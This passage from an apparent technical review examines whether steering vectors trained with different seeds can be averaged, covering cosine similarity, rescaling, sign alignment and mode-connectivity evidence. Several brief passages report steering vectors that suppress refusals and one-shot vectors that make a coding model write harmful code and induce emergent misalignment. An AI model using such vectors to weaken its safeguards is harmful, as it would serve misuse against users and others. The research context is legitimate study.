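The starting vectors alone could therefore produce very low similarity only if training added a vector shorter than the starting one. If the final vectors were much longer than 1, training must have added different vectors in different runs. The paper does not report final lengths, but anyone repeating the experiment could save each starting vector, subtract it from the final one, and compare the results across seeds.

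Wang and colleagues suggest that the model already represents the concept, and that training finds a vector that pushes activations towards this representation. Low similarity between runs is consistent with this, but it means the vector itself is a poor guide to the representation. The vectors for this task work when added in early layers, and later layers may turn different pushes into similar internal states. Some researchers have found mutually orthogonal vectors that all make a model write code. The five runs could also differ in how well their vectors work, which can't be ruled out because the published cosine similarities come without a separate test score for each run.

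### Starting points in the diffusion study

*RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* fits steering vectors to make an image generator imitate a version of itself improved by reinforcement learning, using three training seeds for each of two tasks. On the human-preference task, the three gains were all about 1.36 points and differed by at most 0.006. However, the standard recipe starts every fit from the same mean-difference vectors (the average activation change between the two models), so the seeds did not vary the starting point. The paper also gives no cosine similarities between the vectors from different seeds.

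The two text-rendering fits mentioned earlier, which had nearly equal gains but a cosine similarity of only 0.33, used the same training seed but different starting points. The first started at zero and the second at the mean-difference vectors. The second fit stayed very close to its starting point, with a cosine similarity of 0.97. The change that training added to it had a cosine similarity of 0.90 with the first fit, which consists entirely of what training added. Training therefore added much the same thing in both runs, and most of the apparent disagreement came from the starting vector, as in the two-dimensional example.

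The starting vectors contributed little to the text-rendering gain. Alone, they produced a gain of 0.074, while a longer fit that began from them produced 0.325. The part of the longer fit perpendicular to the starting vectors produced 0.312 on its own, or 96% of the longer fit's gain. If the longer fit also had a cosine similarity of 0.97 with its start, this perpendicular part was only 24% as long as the full vector (√(1 − 0.97²)). A cosine similarity between two such vectors would then mostly measure the part along the starting vectors, which contributes least to the gain.

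The first-order approximation has limits here too. If the gain were a linear function of the vector, the gains from its parts would add up to the gain from the parts combined. The part along the starting vectors gained 0.078 and the perpendicular part gained 0.312, for a sum of 0.390, but together they gained only 0.325.

These results show that a low cosine similarity can come almost entirely from the starting point, which a developer can hold fixed. They do not show how similar the vectors from the three seeds were.

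### Computed vectors that agree

*CircuitSteer* builds its vectors without gradient descent, so no starting values remain in them. It keeps features that are active together and point in compatible directions across layers, then averages their directions within each layer. The similarities given earlier, 0.90 for toxicity and 0.97 for sycophancy (agreeing with the user's stated views), compare two random draws of examples.

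The selected features were less stable than the vectors. Of the connections between features found in at least one of the two draws, 77% appeared in both for toxicity and 58% for sycophancy. Averaging many feature directions removed much of this variation. The steering effects were also stable, at 0.175 ± 0.011 for toxicity and 0.073 ± 0.003 for sycophancy.

How closely the vectors agree depends on the examples. When the researchers kept the sycophancy examples but used another set of contrasting prompts from the same domain, the new vector had a cosine similarity of 0.446 with the original, and its effect fell from 0.070 to 0.014. For toxicity, the same kind of change gave a cosine similarity of 0.944 and a slightly larger effect. Unlike in the two-dimensional example, the vector whose direction changed most also lost most of its effect.

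Vectors computed by a formula can be very similar across runs even when other directions would also work. The formula fixes every entry of the vector, including any part that has no effect on the output, so it reproduces that part each time it runs on similar data. Learned vectors have no such formula, so the parts that don't affect the output can differ between seeds. A cosine similarity of 0.97 between computed vectors is therefore not a suitable standard for learned ones. Low similarity between learned vectors may still matter, however, so their effects need to be checked before it is dismissed as harmless.

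### Comparing directions and effects

Three comparisons can distinguish differences in the vectors' directions from differences in their effects. All three require several vectors trained for the same behaviour with different seeds. Each vector is applied either at the strength learned in its training run or at a strength set by a tuning procedure common to all the vectors.

1. **Compare the vectors.** Compute the cosine similarity of every pair and arrange the results in a matrix. For unrelated random vectors with d entries, the cosines have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of about 1/√d, or 0.016 for 4,096 entries. A similarity of 0.1 is low, but it is still about six standard deviations above zero. Make a second matrix after subtracting each run's starting vector.

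2. **Compare the later activations.** Run the model on the same fixed text with and without each vector, and record the change in activation at a later layer. For run i and prompt x, this is δᵢ(x) = h_late(x, αvᵢ) − h_late(x, 0). Compute the cosine similarity of δᵢ(x) and δⱼ(x) for each prompt, then average over prompts. The residual stream carries the original vector forward, so subtract αvᵢ from δᵢ(x) to isolate how the layers in between responded.

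3. **Compare the outputs prompt by prompt.** Record which prompts each vector steers successfully, and calculate how often each pair of vectors agrees. Two vectors that each succeed on 70% of prompts would agree on 58% by chance if their successes were independent (0.7² + 0.3²).

The second comparison needs a control, because many different vectors may cause similar general changes in later layers. Random vectors of the same length show how much similarity to expect from this effect alone. Comparing the changes in the logits also helps, since a difference in later activations may not affect the output.

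For the third comparison, the best reference is how often the same vector gives matching results when the model samples its outputs again. The diffusion study used a similar reference to test whether its steering vectors solved the same cases as the model they imitated. The imitated model had correctly rendered text in 1,382 cases where the original model failed. The steering vectors succeeded in 75.3% of these cases, slightly more than the 71.6% in which the imitated model itself succeeded when given the same prompts with new random noise.

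The same check can reveal real disagreement. In a test of whether images contain the requested objects, the imitated model succeeded again in 93.3% of the cases where it had succeeded before. The fitted steering vectors succeeded in 91.4% of these cases, but the mean-difference vectors succeeded in only 30.1%.

Taken together, the three comparisons suggest why a set of runs disagrees:

| Vectors | Later activations | Outputs | Likely explanation |
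|---|---|---|---|
| Similar | Similar | Agree | The runs found nearly the same vector |
| Different | Similar | Agree | The vectors differ mainly in parts with little effect |
| Different | Different | Agree | The runs produce the same results in different ways |
| Different | Different | Disagree | The runs share an average score but succeed on different prompts |

The null-space argument predicts the pattern in the second row. A developer should also check whether the pattern holds on prompts outside the training set, because a direction that has no effect on any training prompt may still affect a new one. In the two-dimensional example, (2, 0) and (0, 4) are equally good on the first prompt, but on a new prompt with J = (1, 1) they change the output by 2 and 4 respectively.

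## Averaging the vectors without losing their strength

The main drawback of averaging vectors is that the average is usually shorter than the originals, because they partly cancel where they disagree. A vector that is too short may not steer the model at all, so an average that seems to fail may point in a good direction and need only a larger α.

### The procedure

1. Collect vectors trained for the same model, layer and token positions. If training adjusted α as well, use the products αv.

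2. Align the signs. If the training method leaves open whether v or −v produces the behaviour, flip vectors until they all steer the same way.

3. Decide whether to normalise, which means scaling every vector to the same length before averaging.

4. Average: v̄ = (v₁ + … + vₙ)/n.

5. Rescale v̄ to the typical length a of the original vectors, by multiplying it by a/‖v̄‖.

6. Choose α again on validation prompts, checking fluency as well as the target behaviour. Give the individual vectors the same search, or the average may win through better tuning alone.

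The layer matters when averaging vectors, even though directions can persist from one layer to another. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) compares vectors meant to make a model's written reasoning reflect what influenced its answer. Three of these vectors, from layers between 12 and 41 of Gemma-3-12B, had cosine similarities of 0.49 to 0.82. But a vector added at layer 12 passes through many more layers than one added at layer 41, so the two may need different strengths, and their mean isn't suited to either layer.

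Normalising the vectors before averaging gives each run equal weight. If two perpendicular vectors have lengths 3 and 1, their plain average has a cosine similarity of 0.95 with the longer vector and 0.32 with the shorter. After normalising, the average has a similarity of 0.71 with each. The longer vector shouldn't necessarily count more, since it may be longer only because it was trained without a length limit. Normalising makes little difference if the lengths are within about 10% of one another.

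*Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) uses much the same steps. The method finds the main directions along which a set of activation differences varies, aligns their signs, weights each by the share of the variation it explains, and rescales the sum to the length of the difference-in-means vector at that layer. The directions are perpendicular and have length 1, so weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 would give a sum only 0.68 long. Without rescaling, using three directions instead of one would also weaken the steering, which would confound a comparison between them. However, all the directions come from a single dataset, so the paper illustrates the procedure but does not test it on vectors from different seeds.

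### What averaging keeps and what it cancels

Write the vector from run i as

vᵢ = μ + εᵢ

where μ is the mean over all the seeds one could try and εᵢ is the run's own deviation from it. The average of n runs is μ plus the average deviation. If the deviations are independent, the mean squared length of the average deviation is 1/n of that of a single one, while μ stays the same.

The length of the average follows from multiplying out its square. Suppose every vector has length a and the average cosine similarity between pairs is ρ. Then ‖v̄‖² is 1/n² times the sum of all the products vᵢ·vⱼ. There are n products of a vector with itself, each equal to a², and n(n − 1) products of two different vectors, which average ρa². Therefore

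‖v̄‖² = [na² + n(n − 1)ρa²]/n²

‖v̄‖ = a√((1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n)

This much is exact for vectors of equal length. Estimating how close the average comes to μ takes one more assumption. In a space with thousands of dimensions, independent deviations are usually almost perpendicular to one another and to μ. The product of two different vectors is then about ‖μ‖², so μ has length a√ρ. A single run has a cosine similarity of √ρ with μ, and the average has

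cos(v̄, μ) = √(nρ/(1 + (n − 1)ρ))

If five vectors of length 1 have ρ = 0.3, each has a part along μ of length 0.55 (√0.3) and a deviation of length 0.84 (√0.7). Averaging leaves the part along μ at 0.55 and cuts the deviation to 0.37 (√(0.7/5)). The average therefore has length 0.66, and its cosine similarity with μ is 0.55/0.66 = 0.83, up from 0.55 for a single run.

The third of the length lost in averaging comes entirely from the deviations. If only the part along μ affects behaviour, the plain average steers as strongly as a typical single run, with less unrelated disturbance. Rescaling it to length 1 raises the part along μ to 0.83, which is 1.5 times its value in a single run and may be too much. If the deviations also contribute to the behaviour, the plain average may be too weak. We cannot tell from the formula which is true, so the procedure ends with a new search for α.

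| ρ | Cosine with μ, one run | Length kept, 5 runs | Cosine with μ, 5 runs | Length kept, 20 runs | Cosine with μ, 20 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.95 | 96% | 0.99 | 95% | above 0.99 |
| 0.3 | 0.55 | 66% | 0.83 | 58% | 0.95 |
| 0.1 | 0.32 | 53% | 0.60 | 38% | 0.83 |
| 0.01 | 0.10 | 46% | 0.22 | 24% | 0.41 |
| 0 | none | 45% | none | 22% | none |

Averaging helps little when ρ is high. The two toxicity vectors in *CircuitSteer* have a similarity of 0.90, so averaging them would keep 97% of their length and raise the similarity with μ only from 0.95 to 0.97.

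The number of runs needed grows quickly as ρ falls. Solving the last formula for n gives n = c²(1 − ρ)/(ρ(1 − c²)) for a target similarity c. Reaching c = 0.9 takes 10 runs at ρ = 0.3, 39 at ρ = 0.1 and more than 400 at ρ = 0.01. At ρ = 0, μ has zero length in this model, so there is no common direction to recover. The average then contains only deviations that did not cancel, and rescaling it makes them larger. The learned vectors of Wang and colleagues, whose similarity across five seeds was low, could fall in the low-ρ part of the table.

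Individual vectors can work even when ρ is near zero. In *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, a vector computed on one set of reasoning problems also worked on a separate set of exam questions, and the researchers concluded that similar behaviour does not require a shared direction.

### A check on fine-tuned weights

The formulas apply to any set of vectors with independent deviations, and Jang, Yun and Han (2024) measured such a set in *Model Stock*. They fine-tuned CLIP, a model that relates images to text, 50 times to classify images, changing only the seed. Within each layer, the 50 changes from the original weights had nearly the same length, and the angle between any two was nearly the same, as the μ + ε model would suggest.

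They used the mean of all 50 models as an estimate of μ. A single model was 13.13 from this mean, and averages of two, three and five models were 9.19, 7.44 and 5.63 from it. If the averaged models were among the 50, the distance for an average of n models should be proportional to √(1/n − 1/50), because the mean includes those models. Starting from 13.13, this gives 9.19, 7.42 and 5.63, almost exactly what they measured.

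Accuracy rose as the averages approached the centre. On ImageNet, a standard image-classification test, a single model scored 79.72%, the average of two scored 80.24%, the average of five scored 80.47% and the average of all 50 scored 80.59%. More than half of the gain came from adding the second model. Jang and colleagues also made artificial models by adding random noise to the centre, and these too were more accurate the closer they were to it.

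This is only an analogy for steering vectors. The agreement in distances shows that differences between seeds can behave like independent noise, but not that they do for a vector with a few thousand entries trained on 50 examples. It also doesn't show that the mean of several steering vectors will work better than one of them, because that depends on how the model responds along the line between them.

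### When the sign depends on the seed

Training on desired responses determines the sign of a vector, because the vector must make those responses more probable when α is positive. Methods that only separate two opposite behaviours may not determine the sign. Clark, whose method has this problem, uses a small validation set to choose the sign after training.

A naive average of such vectors cancels some or all of the part they share. In the earlier example of five vectors with ρ = 0.3, if two have the opposite sign, the parts along μ average to (3 − 2)/5 of their normal size, or 0.11 instead of 0.55, while the average deviation still has length 0.37. The similarity with μ is then 0.28, about half that of a single run. If the signs were split equally, μ would cancel completely. Rescaling the average can't fix this, because it enlarges the deviation by the same factor as whatever is left of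 μ.

Garber, Shamir and Srebro (2017) proved a general version of this result in *Communication-efficient Algorithms for Distributed Stochastic Principal Component Analysis*. In their problem, n machines each hold k data points from the same source and estimate the direction along which the data vary most. The calculation does not determine the sign of this direction. If each machine picks a sign at random, in some cases the normalised average has an error of order 1/k however many machines take part, which is hardly better than one machine's estimate. Averaging helps so little because the shared part shrinks as 1/√n, as fast as the noise.

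A single pass over the vectors fixes this. Machine 1 keeps its vector, and every other vector is multiplied by −1 if its dot product with the first is negative. Garber and colleagues proved that the error is then of order 1/(nk) + 1/k², ignoring logarithms and constants that depend on the data. The first term is the error one would hope to get by pooling all nk data points.

This rule suits their problem, where v and −v are equally good answers, but it can do damage when training has already fixed the signs. In the earlier two-dimensional example, (4, −4) and (0, 4) have the same effect despite their negative cosine similarity, and so does their average, (2, 0). A developer who flipped the second vector because of the negative similarity would average (4, −4) and (0, −4) to get (2, −4), which has no effect on the output. A safer method is to test both signs of each vector on validation prompts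 and keep the sign that produces the behaviour.

### Errors that every run shares

Aligning the signs leaves a 1/k² term in the bound of Garber and colleagues, where k is the number of data points per machine. They proved that for some data, adding machines cannot remove this term. It arises because each machine's estimate is slightly biased, on average in the same direction. Ignoring constants, with 100 data points on each of n machines, the two terms in the bound are 1/(100n) and 1/10,000. They are equal at 100 machines, and adding more machines after that helps very little. Giving each machine more data reduces both terms.

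Learned steering vectors can have the same problem, since μ is the average result of the training procedure and may differ from the best possible vector. Suppose μ has a cosine similarity of 0.8 with the best vector, and the deviations are perpendicular to both. A single run at ρ = 0.3 then has a similarity of 0.44 with the best vector (0.55 × 0.8). Averaging five runs raises this to 0.66, but averaging more runs cannot raise it above 0.8.

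Runs share the errors that come from what they have in common. If every run starts from the same nonzero vector, any part of it that survives training belongs to μ, and averaging preserves it. Starting each run from a different random vector puts the surviving parts in the deviations, which averaging shrinks. Similarly, runs trained on the same dataset share errors caused by its quirks, and drawing new examples for each run turns some of those errors into deviations.

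Some shared errors come from the model or the form of the intervention, so neither new seeds nor new data will fix them. *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) reports that on many sets of multiple-choice questions, computed vectors pushed almost half of the answers in the wrong direction. The researchers suspect that these vectors picked up irrelevant factors, such as a preference for option A over option B. They had balanced the positions of the right answers in the training data, so an uneven dataset cannot explain such a preference.

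Braun tried seven kinds of training prompt, and each produced a vector with a different direction. The vectors' performance was correlated across datasets, and none of them removed the variation between questions. Averaging the seven might give a steadier direction. But if steering is unreliable mainly because of how the model represents the behaviour, as Braun concludes, averaging would not make the hard behaviours easier to steer.

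### How long the average should be

Two studies of merged model weights reach opposite conclusions about the length of the average. Jang and colleagues found that, among all combinations of the original and fine-tuned weights, the point nearest to μ is given by the average change multiplied by nρ/(1 + (n − 1)ρ). For five runs with ρ = 0.3, this factor is 0.68, which shortens the already short average to 45% of the length of a single run.

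Applying this correction to averages of two models barely changed ImageNet accuracy, from 80.2% to 80.3%, but raised accuracy on five sets of unusual images from 47.8% to 50.4%. The shrinking may have helped for a reason unrelated to μ, because fine-tuning had lowered accuracy on the unusual images from 47.2% to 46.4%, and moving back towards the starting weights may have restored some of the lost ability.

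*Improving General Text Embedding Model* (2024) merges models trained on different tasks and compares plain averaging with spherical interpolation, which moves from one vector to the other along an arc and so avoids the loss of length. The spherical merges were consistently longer and had lower loss on the combined training data, and the researchers call length a key factor. However, these models were trained on different tasks, so their differences were not noise, and each part that averaging shrank may have been useful for one of the tasks.

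For a steering vector, the two recommendations differ only in the choice of α, because shrinking and stretching leave the direction unchanged. Rescaling the average to length a is a convenient starting point, since strengths that worked for single runs then apply to it too. In the worked example, a sensible search would cover lengths from about 0.45a, where the vector is nearest to μ, to somewhat above a. A developer who tests the average only at its unscaled length of 0.66a could reject a good direction.

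### The "write code" experiment

Averaging steering vectors once appeared to fail because the average was shorter than the original vectors. Jacob G-W (2024), in *I found >800 orthogonal "write code" steering vectors*, began with a vector that made a small chat model, Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat, answer in Python code. The vector came from a method by Mack and Turner, which trains a vector of fixed length, added at layer 8, to change the activations at layer 16 as much as possible. The method doesn't specify a behaviour in advance, so a person then reads the outputs to see what the vector does.

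To find a second coding vector, Jacob G-W trained a new one to reproduce the layer-16 activations that the first had caused. During training, the code removed any component along the first vector, so the result had to be perpendicular to it. Each later vector had to be perpendicular to all the earlier ones. This model's activations have 2,048 entries, so at most 2,048 vectors can be mutually perpendicular. The procedure produced 1,558 before the remaining ones shrank towards zero.

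Roughly the first 800 vectors made the model write code, mostly in Python but sometimes in languages such as JavaScript. The effect weakened as the vector numbers approached 900. From about the 1,032nd vector, most outputs contained no code, and from about the 1,300th, most were refusals.

Jacob G-W then averaged the first few vectors and tested each average on a request the model normally refuses. The average of two sometimes gave code, sometimes a refusal and sometimes a mixture. The average of three gave prose, and the average of 20 gave a plain refusal. The vectors seemed to work individually but not in combination.

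A commenter objected that averaging had made the vectors too short. The individual vectors had a length of 20 and stopped working when scaled down to 7. For perpendicular vectors ρ is zero, so the length formula reduces to a/√n, and an average of eight or more has a length of about 7 or less. As a second explanation, the commenter suggested that each vector might act separately and need a certain size to have any effect. An average of n vectors includes each vector at 1/n of its length, so in that case it should fail from n = 3, where each vector's share drops below 7.

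| Vectors averaged | Length of the average | Length of each share | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 | Code |
| 2 | 14.1 | 10 | Code, refusals or a mixture |
| 3 | 11.5 | 6.7 | Prose |
| 20 | 4.5 | 1 | Refusal |

The explanations call for different corrections. If steering strength depends on the length of the average, multiplying the average by √n restores its length to 20. If it depends on the size of each vector's share, the average should be multiplied by n, which gives the plain sum. For 20 vectors, that sum would have a length of 89, which might be enough to make the output incoherent.

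Jacob G-W tried the smaller correction, multiplying the mean of the first n coding vectors by √n, and the resulting vector again made the model write code. This shows that the missing length was at least a large part of the problem. The result is evidence against the second explanation only when n is above eight, because each vector's share of the scaled mean is then shorter than 7 (4.5 for 20 vectors). With eight or fewer, the scaled vector should work under either explanation.

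The failure at three vectors fits the second explanation better, because the average still had a length of 11.5. But a single vector may also stop working at some length between 20 and 7. Scaling one vector to 11.5 and reading the model's outputs would show whether length alone accounts for the failure.

Either way, the result conflicts with the simplest version of the μ + ε model, in which a vector's effect on behaviour is proportional to its component along μ and depends on nothing else. Averaging preserves that component, so the plain mean should have steered as well as a typical single vector. It didn't, which suggests that the effect has a threshold or that each vector's own direction contributes to it. The shared component must also be small, because if 800 perpendicular vectors all have the same cosine similarity with some direction, that similarity is at most 1/√800, or about 0.035.

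A second commenter found that, on one harmless prompt, different coding vectors added at layer 8 led to very similar activations at layer 16, while randomly chosen vectors did not. The similarity is expected, since Jacob G-W trained the vectors to have this property, but it confirms that the layers in between can turn perpendicular vectors into nearly the same activations.

Rescaling worked less well for three other behaviours. The averaged vectors for writing like an alien species preserved the style, but the model strayed from the subject of the request. Those for setting science and mathematics problems only sometimes produced problems, and those for bypassing refusals sometimes made the model tell stories instead.

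These findings come from one small model, and Jacob G-W judged them mainly by reading sampled outputs, without measuring success rates over many prompts. He also required each vector to be perpendicular to all the previous ones, so they are not independent draws like runs with different seeds. Ordinary runs can share a direction, and if they do, their average will lose less length than the average of these vectors did and will come closer to μ with every run added.

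## Testing whether runs can be averaged and choosing which to include

An average can have the right length and still steer poorly. Two vectors may each work well while the points on the line between them, including their average, do not. Researchers have studied the same problem in the weights of whole networks since 2018, and their tests are easy to adapt to steering vectors.

### Curved paths and straight lines

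A trained network is a point in a space with one dimension per weight. Garipov, Izmailov and colleagues (2018), in *Loss Surfaces, Mode Connectivity, and Fast Ensembling of DNNs*, trained pairs of image classifiers from different random starting weights and measured the error at points between them. Along the straight line between two networks, the test error of one network type rose to 90% on a ten-class task, which is no better than guessing. For two other types it peaked at 80% and 66%.

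They then placed a third point between each pair of networks and trained it to keep the loss low on the two segments joining it to the networks. The error stayed almost constant along this bent path. The existence of such a low-loss path is called mode connectivity. It doesn't make averaging safe, because the average of two networks lies on the straight line between them.

In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019) studied when the error stays low along the straight line between two trained networks' weights. They trained two copies of a network from the same starting weights, changing only the data order and the random alterations to the images, and measured the error at 30 evenly spaced points along the line. They defined the error barrier as the highest error on the line minus the mean error of the two ends, and counted anything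 under two percentage points as no barrier.

Only the smallest network passed the test when the copies separated at the start of training. For the others, error at points between the copies' weights rose to the level of guessing. This rise disappeared when the copies shared the first 1.5% to 3% of training (for two networks on small images) or the first 16% to 20% (for two on ImageNet). The larger networks therefore needed to share some early training as well as a random starting point.

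*Averaging Weights Leads to Wider Optima and Better Generalization* (Izmailov, Podoprikhin and colleagues, 2018) averages weights from a single run. Its method, stochastic weight averaging, trains a network for most or all of the usual time, then continues with a learning rate high enough to keep the weights moving. It saves the weights at regular intervals during this second stage and averages them. Ten epochs (passes through the data) of this raised the ImageNet accuracy of a standard network by 0.8 points. The saved networks lay near the edge of a low-loss region, and their average lay closer to its centre. The average often had slightly higher training loss but lower test error.

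### Model soups

Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Model soups*, averaged the weights of separately fine-tuned models. In their main experiment they fine-tuned CLIP on ImageNet 72 times, with randomly chosen learning rates, training lengths and other settings. They compared two main recipes. The uniform soup is the simpler one:

1. Fine-tune every model from the same pretrained weights.
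2. Average the weights of all of them.

The greedy soup needs a validation set, separate from the training and test data:

1. Score every model on the validation set and sort the models from best to worst.
2. Start the soup with the best model.
3. Add the next model to the average and score the new average.
4. Keep the new model if the score is at least as high as before, and otherwise drop it.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 to the end of the list.

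| Method | ImageNet accuracy | Mean accuracy on five sets of unusual images |
|---|---|---|
| Best single model | 80.38% | 47.83% |
| Second-best single model | 79.89% | 43.87% |
| Uniform soup of 72 | 79.97% | 51.45% |
| Greedy soup of 5 | 81.03% | 50.75% |
| Greedy soup, models in random order | 80.79% | 51.30% |

The greedy recipe kept five of the 72 models. On ImageNet, the average of all 72 was slightly worse than the best single model, but on unusual images it was 3.6 points better. With a much larger image model, the greedy recipe kept 14 of 58 runs and scored 90.94%, against 90.72% for the run with the best validation score. Gains on text classification were smaller. For the language model T5, they ranged from 0.1 to 0.8 points on four tasks, and for BERT they were zero on two of the four.

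Wortsman and colleagues found that the uniform soup beat the best single model only when every model in it was accurate. There could be barriers between models trained with high learning rates, but these models were also less accurate, so the greedy recipe left them out. Averaging two models tended to help more when they had moved from the pretrained weights in more different directions, so low cosine similarity alone is not a reason to reject a pair.

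These runs differed in settings as well as seeds, so the gains come partly from choosing among settings. Jang and colleagues varied only the seed, so their experiment is closer to the problem here.

### Later results on when interpolation works

The nearest parallel to training several steering vectors on small datasets is *Full Fine-Tuning is not the Problem* (Mrabah, Ben Ayed and Granger, 2026), which fine-tuned CLIP on one labelled image per class, with the seed determining which images each run saw. On all three datasets tested, there was no loss barrier on the straight line between two runs, whether the loss was measured on the full training set or on the test set. Some mixture of the two runs also had a lower loss than either run alone.

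The runs were still far apart. The distance between two runs was 1.05 to 1.20 times the average distance they had moved from the pretrained weights. If both runs moved equally far, the cosine similarity between their weight changes is 1 − D²/2, where D is this ratio, which gives 0.28 to 0.45.

This result holds for plain gradient descent. With Adam at the same learning rate, the first update was 82 to 213 times as large, and accuracy collapsed. In a wider test on six datasets, shrinking Adam's first update to match gradient descent's raised mean accuracy from 14.5% to 76.0%. Changing the optimiser can change how far runs move from their starting point, so developers should test their own training recipe before relying on someone else's result.

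Hepburn, Zielke and Raulf (2025), in *Linear Mode Connectivity under Data Shifts for Deep Ensembles of Image Classifiers*, found that training copies of a network on separate portions of a dataset could break the straight-line connection between them, even when the other sources of randomness were fixed. Smaller learning rates and larger batches partly helped. In some cases the loss barrier was small but accuracy still fell by up to 15% along the line between the copies, so checking loss alone can miss a failure.

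Weight similarity also predicted barriers poorly in their experiments. Some simple networks had no barrier between them even though their weights were nearly perpendicular, and some deep networks with very similar weights did have one. Connected networks tended to make the same mistakes, which limits the gain from combining them.

A small amount of mixing can help even when an equal mixture hurts. In *BUMP*, Kiss, Muntag and colleagues (2026) interpolated between independently trained image classifiers after matching up their neurons. Accuracy rose slightly near each end, then fell towards the middle. For the widest of their main sets of networks, a mixture of 90% of one network and 10% of the other was on average 0.18 points more accurate than the nearer network. Moving the same distance in a random direction gave no gain, so the second network contributed more than random noise. A steering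 test with 200 prompts would not detect an improvement this small, but a test that tries only the midpoint would miss even a larger improvement near either end.

A barrier may also be a sign that two solutions work differently. In *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2023) trained some classifiers on images with an added box whose position indicated the class, and others on images without it. The first group relied on the box and the second on the image itself. Models from the two groups could be joined by curved low-loss paths but not by straight ones. Lubana and colleagues argue that if a barrier remains on the straight line even after neurons are reordered to match, the two models rely on different features of the input.

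### What carries over to steering vectors

Averaging the weights of independently trained networks can mix unrelated features, a problem that steering vectors avoid. Swapping two hidden neurons, together with all their connections, leaves a network's output unchanged, so two networks can store the same feature in different places.

With three or more networks, the pairwise matches must also be consistent, so that mapping neurons from network A to B to C and back to A returns each one to its original position. *Model Merging* (Crisostomi, 2026) develops an algorithm that enforces this by mapping all the networks into one shared ordering. Steering vectors don't need matching because they all act on the same frozen model.

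Steering runs can also share a starting point, such as v = 0, inside a model that has already finished training. This makes them more like fine-tuned models than networks trained from scratch. But fine-tuning from shared weights does not always give connected solutions. *Speculative inferences about path dependence in LLM supervised fine-tuning* reviews experiments in which fine-tuned copies of BERT were often disconnected, while copies of RoBERTa, a similar model with much longer pretraining, were connected. The post speculates that the longer pretraining explains the difference.

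Barriers can also occur when the model is frozen. *Input Space Mode Connectivity in Deep Neural Networks* (2024) keeps an image classifier fixed, interpolates between two inputs that both get a low loss for the same class, and generally finds a barrier between them. A steering vector, like an image, enters the frozen network and passes through nonlinear layers, so there can be a barrier between two steering vectors as well.

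### Experiments with learned steering vectors

The most direct evidence comes from one-shot steering vectors, which are trained by gradient descent on a single example to make a chosen response more or less likely. *Do safety-relevant LLM steering vectors optimized on a single example generalize?* tests interpolation between vectors that reduce refusals. Vectors trained on different examples had very low cosine similarity, yet the training loss did not increase along the line between two of them, a property called linear mode connectivity. Changing the training example is usually a larger change than changing the seed, so the result is encouraging for averaging runs that share their data.

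A follow-up post, *One-shot steering vectors cause emergent misalignment, too*, describes four vectors that each make a coding model write a different kind of harmful code. They also made its answers to unrelated questions more harmful. Their pairwise cosine similarities ranged from 0.217 to 0.374, with a median of 0.272. In the comments, a reader asked whether an average of such vectors would still affect unrelated answers. The author tried it and replied, after skimming some samples, that it seemed to. The reply gives no success rate and mentions no rescaling. At a similarity of 0.272, a plain average would keep 80% of the length with two vectors and 67% with four, which would be a moderate loss of strength.

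*Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) reports success rates for averaging steering vectors, but the vectors came from different prompts rather than different seeds. For each of 30 prompts, the researchers optimised a string of text to append, measured how it changed the activations, and used that change as a steering vector. The mean of the 30 vectors worked on 20 prompts, while giving each prompt its own vector worked on 15. At double the strength, the mean worked on 24 and the individual vectors on 19. Extra length does not explain the mean's advantage, because a mean cannot be longer than the average length of its parts and both methods improved at the higher strength. The test used the same 30 prompts that supplied the vectors, so it doesn't show how well the mean would work on new ones.

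Jacob G-W's "write code" vectors are the main example of failed averaging, at least until he rescaled the result. None of these experiments measures barriers between vectors that differ only in seed.

### When the average is at least as good as a typical run

Two conditions together guarantee that averaging does no harm to the loss. The first is that the model's outputs are linear in v, so that for every prompt x

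o(x, v) = o(x, 0) + A(x)v

where A(x) = αJ(x), with J(x) the Jacobian. The second is that the loss ℓ is convex in the outputs, which means that the loss of an average of outputs is never more than the average of their losses.

The proof takes two steps. Put the average vector v̄ = (v₁ + … + vₙ)/n into the first equation:

o(x, v̄) = o(x, 0) + A(x)(v₁ + … + vₙ)/n = [o(x, v₁) + … + o(x, vₙ)]/n

So the average vector produces the average of the runs' outputs. Convexity then gives

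ℓ(o(x, v̄)) ≤ [ℓ(o(x, v₁)) + … + ℓ(o(x, vₙ))]/n

Averaging both sides over the prompts gives L(v̄) ≤ [L(v₁) + … + L(vₙ)]/n. The same argument works for unequal weights, so the loss at any point on the line between two runs' vectors is at most the corresponding weighted average of their losses.

The bound guarantees only that the average vector's loss is no higher than the mean loss of the runs, so the average can still do worse than the best run. If three runs have losses of 0.5, 0.6 and 1.9, the average vector could have a loss of up to 1.0, twice that of the best run. The proof also covers only the loss on fixed texts. When the model writes freely, each token affects the next, and a lower loss on fixed texts need not mean a higher success rate.

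The ordinary language-modelling loss is convex in the logits, but some steering losses are not. The follow-up post on one-shot vectors uses the squared difference between the log probability of the target text and a preset value, to avoid pushing that probability too high. Suppose the vocabulary has three tokens and the target token has a logit of 0 in both runs. Run 1 gives the other two tokens logits of 2 and −2, and run 2 gives them −2 and 2. The target then has a probability of 0.117 and a log probability of −2.14 in each run. If the outputs are linear in the steering vector, the average vector makes all three logits zero, which raises the target's probability to 0.333 and its log probability to −1.10.

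The ordinary loss falls from 2.14 to 1.10, as the proof requires. But if the preset value is −2.14, the squared loss rises from 0 to 1.09 because the average overshoots that value. A developer who sees a barrier in this kind of squared loss should check whether the average steers too strongly before concluding that the average fails.

### How strong steering breaks linearity

For a small push, a network's response is close to linear. The next term in the expansion of an output is quadratic, ½α²vᵀHv, where the matrix H describes how the output curves. For two vectors, the mean of their quadratic terms exceeds the quadratic term of their average by

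(α²/8)(v₁ − v₂)ᵀH(v₁ − v₂)

This is the gap between averaging the outputs and averaging the vectors. It grows with the square of α, while the linear effect of steering grows in proportion to α. If the gap is 5% of the linear effect at α = 1, it is 40% at α = 8. Beyond that, the expansion itself becomes unreliable. The gap also grows with the square of the distance between the vectors, so it is largest for runs that found very different vectors.

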